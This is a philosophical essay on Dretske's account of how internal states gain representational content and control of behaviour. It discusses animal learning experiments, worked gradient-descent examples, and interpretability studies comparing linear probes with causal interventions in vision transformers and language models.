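Even for a Perfect Learner, the argument only favours distant conditions over nearby ones. Robert Cummins objects in *Covariance III*, a book chapter on Dretske, that it doesn't help decide whether a state is about mice or shrews when both trigger it. It doesn't help with monarchs and viceroys either, since they are equally far from the bird's eye. He also argues that the appeal to functions adds nothing, since Dretske rules out the nearby stimuli simply because C doesn't reliably correlate with them.

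The argument may also imply that C is about a condition further from the animal than Dretske intended. Suppose the rat learns that pressing brings food during a tone as well as during the light, and that both now trigger C. The condition that accompanies C in both cases is that pressing will bring food, and the light is only one sign of it.

### Success, sensory causes and correction

Later philosophers have tried to choose between the candidates in other ways, and their theories give different verdicts on the viceroy.

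On Shea's 2018 account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with the state explains how the animal's behaviour succeeded in the past. Avoiding a butterfly succeeded when the butterfly would have tasted foul, whatever its species. So the bird's C seems to represent a foul-tasting butterfly, and to misrepresent viceroys and harmless monarchs. This is close to the answer that Lockery and Stich attributed to Dretske, but it doesn't require perfect indication, because an imperfect correlation can explain past success. Shea's account need not imply that the rat is wrong about unrewarded flashes. To explain why the rat did well over a whole session, it may be enough that C correlated with the light and that pressing in the light was usually rewarded.

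Neander held that a simple perceptual state represents the kind of thing the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The bird's eyes respond to orange wings with black veins, not to the foul-tasting substance, so on this view C represents something with that appearance. When the bird avoids a viceroy, C is correct, although the bird misses a meal. C can still be wrong, for example if a dead leaf triggers it in poor light, because responding to leaves is not part of the system's function. But this content doesn't explain why avoiding the butterflies was worthwhile, since their appearance does the bird no harm.

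Both theories appeal to the past, whereas *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) appeals to what the animal would learn next. On this theory, a state represents the condition that it would come to indicate better if the animal's error-correcting learning changed it at all. When Buckner's daughter was three, she saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but it is natural to say that she mistook the tiger for a cat. Buckner thinks we can say this because a child like her will learn the difference once she discovers her mistake. A frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever doesn't mistake them for flies, because it has no way of learning better.

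Buckner uses Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, to show how an animal could correct itself without a teacher. The model is a network that predicts its next sensory input from the previous one and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. Similarly, a child who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and can tell from its silence that something was wrong. Because the network has fewer internal units than inputs, it can't store every pattern separately. Over time it tends to group features that regularly occur together, such as those of a species.

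Buckner does not discuss the monarchs, but the theory's implications for them depend on what the bird could learn. A viceroy has a black line across its hind wing that a monarch lacks. If a bird that ate more viceroys would learn to use the line, its C already represents monarchs, or perhaps noxious butterflies, and misrepresents viceroys. If the bird would never learn to tell them apart, C represents neither monarchs nor noxious butterflies. The theory is hard to apply here because a bird that avoids every butterfly with this appearance never finds out that some are harmless. We have to imagine it eating more of them, and whether it would learn the difference may depend on how many it eats and what else it learns from them.

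Buckner's theory is also of limited use to Dretske. It assigns a simpler kind of content to the basic conditioning Dretske discussed, so it may not apply to the rat. What C would later indicate also can't explain why training gave C control of pressing. Buckner avoids backward causation by making each correction depend only on present predictions and inputs. So even if the theory correctly identifies what some states represent, that content is not a structuring cause of their recruitment. Shea's account does better here because the successes it relies on happened during training.

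### Presenting the cues apart

When two conditions have always occurred together, an experimenter can present one without the other. Suppose a fan hummed whenever the lamp was on during the rat's training. Afterwards, the experimenter lights the lamp with the fan off on some trials and runs the fan with the lamp off on others. These test trials should bring no food, because food would teach the rat something new about the separate cues. They should also be few, since the rat learns from the absence of food too. Half the rats should get the light first and half the hum. Additional groups, each trained with only one cue, would show whether rats can learn about each cue.

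Kamin's tests of overshadowing and Garcia and Koelling's experiment with tastes, lights and noises both had this general form. If the rat presses for the light but not for the hum, the light is enough to trigger the response. The rat would presumably have learned to press even if the fan had never hummed, so by Dretske's criterion C represents the light and not the hum. If it presses for both, either cue is enough. If it presses for neither, it may have learned about the combination, or the change may have disrupted its response.

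The test is less useful for deciding whether C represents the light or the food. We can separate the two by lighting the lamp while switch B is open, so that pressing brings no food. On either view, we would expect the rat to press at first, since the light looks the same as before, and to press less after many unrewarded flashes.

We could learn more by recording from the neurons. If C still occurred at every flash after the rat had stopped pressing, only C's connection to the movement would have changed, and it would be natural to say that C represented the light. If C stopped occurring, food would be a better candidate for what it represented. But someone who holds that content depends on past success could still say that C had represented food during training and had since stopped being useful.

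An experimenter could separate appearance from taste by raising monarch butterflies on a harmless plant. A trained bird would presumably avoid these monarchs too. Shea, Neander and Buckner could all accept this result, because their theories differ over whether the bird has made a mistake, not over what it will do.

Buckner thinks researchers can settle more by giving the animal a new cue and seeing what it infers. For about two decades, researchers had disagreed over whether chimpanzees and some birds represent what another animal *sees* or only its line of gaze. Buckner describes a 2016 experiment in which he, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber tested this with ravens, which hide food differently when another raven is watching. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole to find and steal food that an experimenter was hiding. Later they hid food themselves next to a covered window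 with the peephole open, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a raven was watching through the open window, not as they did when the window was covered and the peephole closed.

The ravens can't have been responding to another raven's gaze, because none was visible during the test. Buckner concludes that they represented seeing. Some remained sceptical, and it seems possible that the ravens had simply learned from their own thefts that food near an open peephole is easy to steal.

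## Trained neural networks: why some internal states gain control of output

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs. Researchers can record every unit in a network, which nobody can do with the cells in a rat's brain, and they can change any unit and see what happens to the output. They also know the rule that adjusted the weights, whereas psychologists still disagree about the rule by which rats learn. So it should be easier in networks than in rats to find out why some internal states gain control of output and others don't.

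### Beliefs in the connections

Philosophers were applying Dretske's account to networks by the 1990s. Skokowski (1996), in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*, used the example of a network that Gorman and Sejnowski had trained to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. Skokowski took B to carry information about A if A causes B and B occurs only if A occurs. Training causes the network's weights, so the first condition holds. For the second, Skokowski argued that a network has so many possible settings that it is extremely unlikely to end up recognising sonar echoes by chance. The weights therefore carry information about the training that produced them.

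Here H is a type of history and W is a type of setting. Training on the same echoes in a different order might change some weights, but the network would still learn the task. Skokowski thought that brains may acquire some implicit beliefs in the same way, when learning creates a lasting structure that lets F cause M.

This moves the belief from C to the connections, so the rat's belief would be the strengthened path from C to the paw rather than the state that the light sets off. Skokowski's *Structural Content* (2004) adds that agents don't explicitly use the content of such states in their reasoning, although the content helps to explain their behaviour. This view avoids part of Ludwig's objection about timing, because the weights carry their information from the moment they exist and don't have to acquire a function first. But the same weights would work as well if they had come about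 by accident, so the information still has no effect of its own when the network classifies a new echo.

The argument from large numbers also supports a weaker claim than premise 4, which says that training gave C control because C indicated F. If a network recognises mines, it has almost certainly had suitable training. It doesn't follow that any of its states had to indicate mines during that training, just as the lucky blind rat's C didn't have to indicate the light.

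### A robot with unused knowledge

In *Robot Baby 2001*, Cohen, Oates and colleagues wanted a robot to learn what its internal states mean, rather than have engineers decide. They contrast this with a statistics program that finds that ice-cream sales rise with temperature. The result means something to an ice-cream company, which can act on it, but nothing to the program. Following Dretske, they count a state as meaningful if it reliably indicates something outside the robot and the robot uses that relation when it acts.

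Their robot read its sensors ten times a second. One method grouped stretches of readings with similar shapes, such as those from whenever the robot passed an object. Matt Schmill then had the robot learn rules for how likely a given action was to lead from one kind of state to another. The robot used these rules to plan, so the groups were meaningful in Dretske's sense.

Another method analyzed 22,535 readings, each a list of yes-or-no facts such as whether the robot was touching something. It counted which conditions began and ended together, using four-cell tables like those psychologists use to measure contingency. It found, for example, that the robot stopped when it touched an object and then moved forward while pushing it. But the robot used these patterns only to find more patterns, so Cohen and colleagues say they were not meaningful. In this case, a strong contingency was enough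 for the robot to store a pattern, but not for that pattern to control its wheels.

The robot is a less helpful test of premise 4. In Dretske's rat, food determines which of several internal states comes to cause pressing. The robot's designers mostly had it find patterns first and connect them to actions afterwards, so even the patterns it used did not first enter its memory as a result of rewarded actions. The designers admit that this strategy is "almost certainly wrong", because what a robot should represent depends on what it is trying to do.

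Cohen and colleagues also doubt Dretske's requirement that a state must acquire its function through learning. Cohen and Litch (1999), in *What are contentful mental states*, had argued that his theory relies on a distinction between kinds of representation that researchers can't maintain in practice when studying robots. If the distinction is between functions that a system learns and functions that a designer gives it, it is hard to apply to a robot, because somebody chose the robot's sensors, its learning method and the form its patterns could take, and the robot learned the rest. Dretske could answer that experimenters and evolution also settle a good deal for the rat. His theory requires that learning, not the designer, connected the particular state to the particular movement.

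### From reward to backpropagation

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, is the closest artificial counterpart to the rat's training. Radical enactivists think cognitive science should do without representations, and they often cite the control of movement as a clear case where none are needed. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021) replies that reinforcement-learning models of movement can be interpreted as using representations. This claim leaves open whether what the models' internal states indicate explains how those states came to control the movement.

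Most networks learn from an error signal rather than from rewards. They use backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. Rupert extends Dretske's approach to cover this. On his view, a state that tracks something is a mental representation if three conditions hold:

- It belongs to a larger system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour.
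- It helps to guide behaviour towards the very thing it tracks.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation.

Rupert is answering William Ramsey, who objects that a state of this kind only passes causes along, as a relay does. Ramsey adds that the relations it depends on occur widely, including in thermostats and immune systems, which can be explained without mentioning representation. Rupert replies that this argument would rule out far too much. Electrostatic forces also operate everywhere, yet biologists still explain things by nucleic acids, whose bonds depend on those forces. This is a good reply to Ramsey, but it assumes that backpropagation gives a state its role at least partly because of what the state tracks, which is close to what Dretske's critics deny.

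### Requiring that a state be used

Recent work on representation in networks usually requires a state to do more than carry information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ways in which researchers use the word "representation". In the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A rat's internal state may then represent the texture of a maze's walls, even though this information doesn't help the rat find food. In the second, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a form that later stages could use. In the third, the state must affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues don't call any of the three correct, but they apply the distinction to language models. To show that a model's state represents a concept in the third sense, researchers must show that the state correlates with the concept and that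 changing the state changes the model's output in a predictable way.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes theories on which a state's content depends on what causes the state from theories on which it depends on what the state does. It reports a widespread belief that neither kind is complete alone, and says that theories increasingly appeal to both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory that bases content solely on evolutionary history will struggle with language models, which did not evolve. Dretske's account avoids this problem because it bases content on individual learning, and a language model has its own training history.

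*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that theories that explain content by selection and later use assume a system already organised to use its states, so they can't explain how such a system first arose. For a trained network, the origin of this organisation seems fairly simple to explain, because its designers supply the output units and the connections to them. Before training, the states on those connections have little or no useful effect.

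These papers mostly discuss what makes a state a representation. If a state must be used to count as one, the rat's C qualified once it caused pressing. Dretske's critics accept that C caused pressing but disagree with him about how it came to be used. In a network, the training rule explains at least part of how a state comes to be used.

### One step of training

Take a network with a single output unit and several internal states that feed it. State i has activity xᵢ, and its connection to the output has weight wᵢ. The output is the sum of each activity times its weight:

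y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

Let t be the correct answer for this example, so that the error is t − y. Training tries to reduce the squared error, or more conveniently half of it, ½(t − y)². If we increase wᵢ slightly, the output rises by xᵢ times that increase, so this quantity falls at the rate (t − y)xᵢ. Gradient training therefore changes each weight in proportion to that rate:

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives a rule of the same form for a unit that outputs a probability, and notes that the change grows with both the error and the inputs. If a state is inactive on an example, its weight doesn't change.

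Now suppose the network has to output 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off. It has two internal states, C₁ and C₂, and both are active whenever the light is on and never otherwise. C₁ has an activity of 1 when the light is on, and C₂ has an activity of 2. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first lit example the output is 0, so the error is 1. The weight of C₁ goes up by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 and that of C₂ by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. On dark examples both states are inactive and nothing changes. Training continues as follows:

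| Lit example | Error | New weight of C₁ | New weight of C₂ | C₁ adds to output | C₂ adds to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.70 |
| After many more | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Although C₁ and C₂ indicate the light equally well, C₂ ends with twice the weight of C₁. Since C₂ is also twice as active, it has four times as much influence on the output.

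Suppose the network counts as answering "on" when its output is above 0.5. If we silence C₁ after training, the output when the light is on falls to 0.8 and the answer stays the same. If we silence C₂ instead, the output falls to 0.2 and the answer changes. An observer could tell equally well from either state alone whether the light was on.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gave the same split of 0.8 to 0.2 for overshadowing. *Adaptive Scaling* (2017) points out that inputs on a larger scale effectively have a higher learning rate. Each state's contribution here grows in proportion to the square of its activity, so doubling the activity has the same effect as quadrupling a stimulus's learning rate in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

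The starting weights matter too. If C₁ starts with a weight of 0.5 and C₂ with 0, training ends with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. C₁ then contributes 0.6 and C₂ only 0.4, although C₂ is still twice as active.

### What the rule responds to

The change in a weight depends on the error and the activity of one state on the current example. The rule has no term for what caused the activity or for whether the state would have been inactive without the light. If a random-number generator had driven C₂ and happened to match the light on every training example, the final weights would have been identical. This follows from the formula, whereas the same claim about rats rests on an assumption about how synapses work. Hofmann and Schulte's argument that co-instantiation is the causally relevant factor is therefore easier to make for the network.

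But the two-state example is also a problem for the critics if they explain control by correlation alone. C₁ and C₂ both correlate perfectly with the light, so correlation can't explain why C₂ gained more control. The critics need a measure that grows with the size of a state's activity, such as covariance. If the light is on for half the examples, the covariance with the correct answer is 0.25 for C₁ and 0.5 for C₂. The critics could instead cite the starting weights and the whole sequence of activities and errors, which together determine the result.

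Dretske can reply that premise 4 is not about how much control a state gains when several indicate F equally well. If an engineer wires two equally accurate thermostats to a furnace, the one with the stronger current may do most of the switching, but the engineer still wired in both because they indicated the temperature. Likewise, if a state was active at random, with no relation to the light, further training would remove any weight it had gained by chance.

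The greater activity of C₂ decides the outcome only when either state alone could produce the correct output. Suppose that C₂ is still twice as active as C₁ when both are active, but is now active in 90 per cent of lit examples and 10 per cent of dark ones, while C₁ is still active in every lit example and no dark ones. The light is on for half the examples, and each step applies the average change over all examples. After one step, the weights are 0.05 for C₁ and 0.09 for C₂, so when both are active C₂ has 3.6 times the influence. After 20 steps, C₁ contributes about 0.30 to the output and C₂ about 0.65. But C₂'s mistakes keep producing errors, and the only weights that remove every error are 1 for C₁ and 0 for C₂. After 500 steps, C₁ contributes about 0.98 and C₂ less than 0.02.

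With enough training, the more reliable state takes over from the more active one. This is the rule's best support for Dretske, but it is only partial, because reliability here means how well a state matched the correct answers on the training examples, whatever the reason for the match. The takeover is also gradual. If C₂ were wrong on one example in a hundred instead of one in ten, C₁ would need about ten times as many steps to replace it. The first error therefore makes no sudden difference, so the rule doesn't favour strict indication.

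Backpropagation raises a further difficulty for Dretske in networks with more than one layer. In his account of the rat, C already responds to the light, and training gives it a connection to pressing. In a deeper network, training also changes what the internal states respond to. Suppose an input u reaches an internal state through a weight v, and the state reaches the output through a weight w. In the simplest case, the state's activity is vu and the output is wvu. The two changes are then:

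- Δw = η(t − y)vu
- Δv = η(t − y)wu

If w, the connection to the output, is zero, then v, the connection from the input, doesn't change. So training doesn't change what a state responds to while that state has no influence on the output. With input u = 1, v = 0.5, w = 0.1, target t = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1, the output is 0.05 and the error is 0.95. The update then increases w by 0.0475 and v by 0.0095.

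In such a network, a state often comes to indicate some condition F partly because it already had a little control over the output. Dretske could say that each training step recruits the state again because of how well it indicates F by then, which seems a reasonable extension of his view. But indication is then partly an effect of recruitment, which was supposed to depend on it, and this makes it harder to single out indication as the reason the state gained control.

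### Counting squares

The two-state network suggests that how well we can read something from a state may be a poor guide to how much the state affects the output. Researchers have tested this on real networks. They usually measure what can be read with a linear probe, a simple classifier that is trained to predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal activities. They also alter the activities and look for a change in the output to find out what the network uses.

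Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did both with a vision transformer that counts objects. This type of network divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Their network updates the tokens through 12 layers, and a separate summary token gathers information about the whole image for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the network further on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles, with 100 images for each number, until it counted perfectly on the training images and on new ones.

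They then took pairs of images, for example one with two objects, A and B, and another with only A. They copied the token for A from the first image into the same place in the second and let the network continue. Copying it in the middle layers changed the network's answer from one to two, even though the second image already contained A. The answer stayed at one when they copied the token in the early or final layers.

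The probe results did not match the swap results. In the middle layers, where swapping A's token changed the answer, a probe recovered the number of objects from the object tokens only poorly. In the final layers, the probe succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but swapping the tokens had no effect. A probe could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

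The network's layout partly explains the final-layer result. Object tokens can affect the answer only while later layers still pass their contents to the summary token. After that, an object token may indicate the count almost perfectly and still have no effect on the answer, like a state in the rat with no nerve leading to the paw. A state with no path to the output also has no effect on the error, so the training rule makes no adjustments on account of it.

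The middle-layer result is more surprising, but it doesn't show that uninformative states controlled the output. A linear probe detects only what a weighted sum can recover, so the tokens may have held information about the count in another form. They may also have held partial information. Moving one object's token from an image with three objects into an image with one raised the answer to two but never to three.

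### Truth in a language model

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to be deceptive and had to answer "True" or "False" to simple factual statements, such as ones about cities or chemical elements. The researchers used a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activity of one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each was aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

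The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 that ranked high on both lists | 13% |
| 54 that ranked high on both lists | 27% |
| Features that ranked high only for the probe | 6% |
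| Random features | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not mean it had stopped working. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did, but affected the answers less.

Part of the difference arises because the researchers put influential features in one group and kept them out of another. The difference was also smaller, at 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. A comparison using only the probe's features is less open to this criticism. The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6 per cent of answers. When the researchers also considered how active each feature was, the 16 they selected changed nearly 18 per cent.

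This fits the two-state network, in which a state's influence is its weight times its activity. But in that network the weight was also proportional to activity, while in the language model a feature's average activity was almost unrelated to how sensitive the answer was to it (the correlation was 0.07). That isn't very surprising, because many layers lie between a feature and the answer, and training shaped the model for far more than judging statements true or false.

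Other networks give mixed results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the models' internal states, but removing the directions the probes found had about as little effect as removing random directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, changing the activity along the probe's direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, the probe was similarly informative, but changing the activity along its direction had no reliable effect.

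Probes can also mislead researchers about what information a state carries. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. To tell which one the probe detects, researchers would need to vary one while holding the other constant.

### Changing the training

These experiments show that a state can carry the relevant information without controlling a network's output. Dretske's view allows this, since his C indicated the light before C affected pressing. The experiments also count against the stronger claim that the states carrying the most readable information gain the most control. A supporter of Dretske might accept that claim, but premise 4 doesn't require it.

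Both experiments altered networks that had finished training, so they show which states control output but not how those states gained control. The truth probe also drew on the features that changed Gemma's answers. Dretske could say that training gave these features control because they tracked truth. His critics could say that training did so because of how the features' activity had coincided with errors. The results fit either explanation.

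To test premise 4, researchers would have to change the training. They could train several copies of a network from the same starting weights, and vary how often one internal state matched the correct answer while keeping its average activity the same. In other copies, they could vary its activity and keep the match rate the same. If the state's control of output depended on the match rate, this would support the weaker, probabilistic version of premise 4. But no experiment of this kind could favour indication over a lucky match, since the gradient rule changes the weights in the same way for both.
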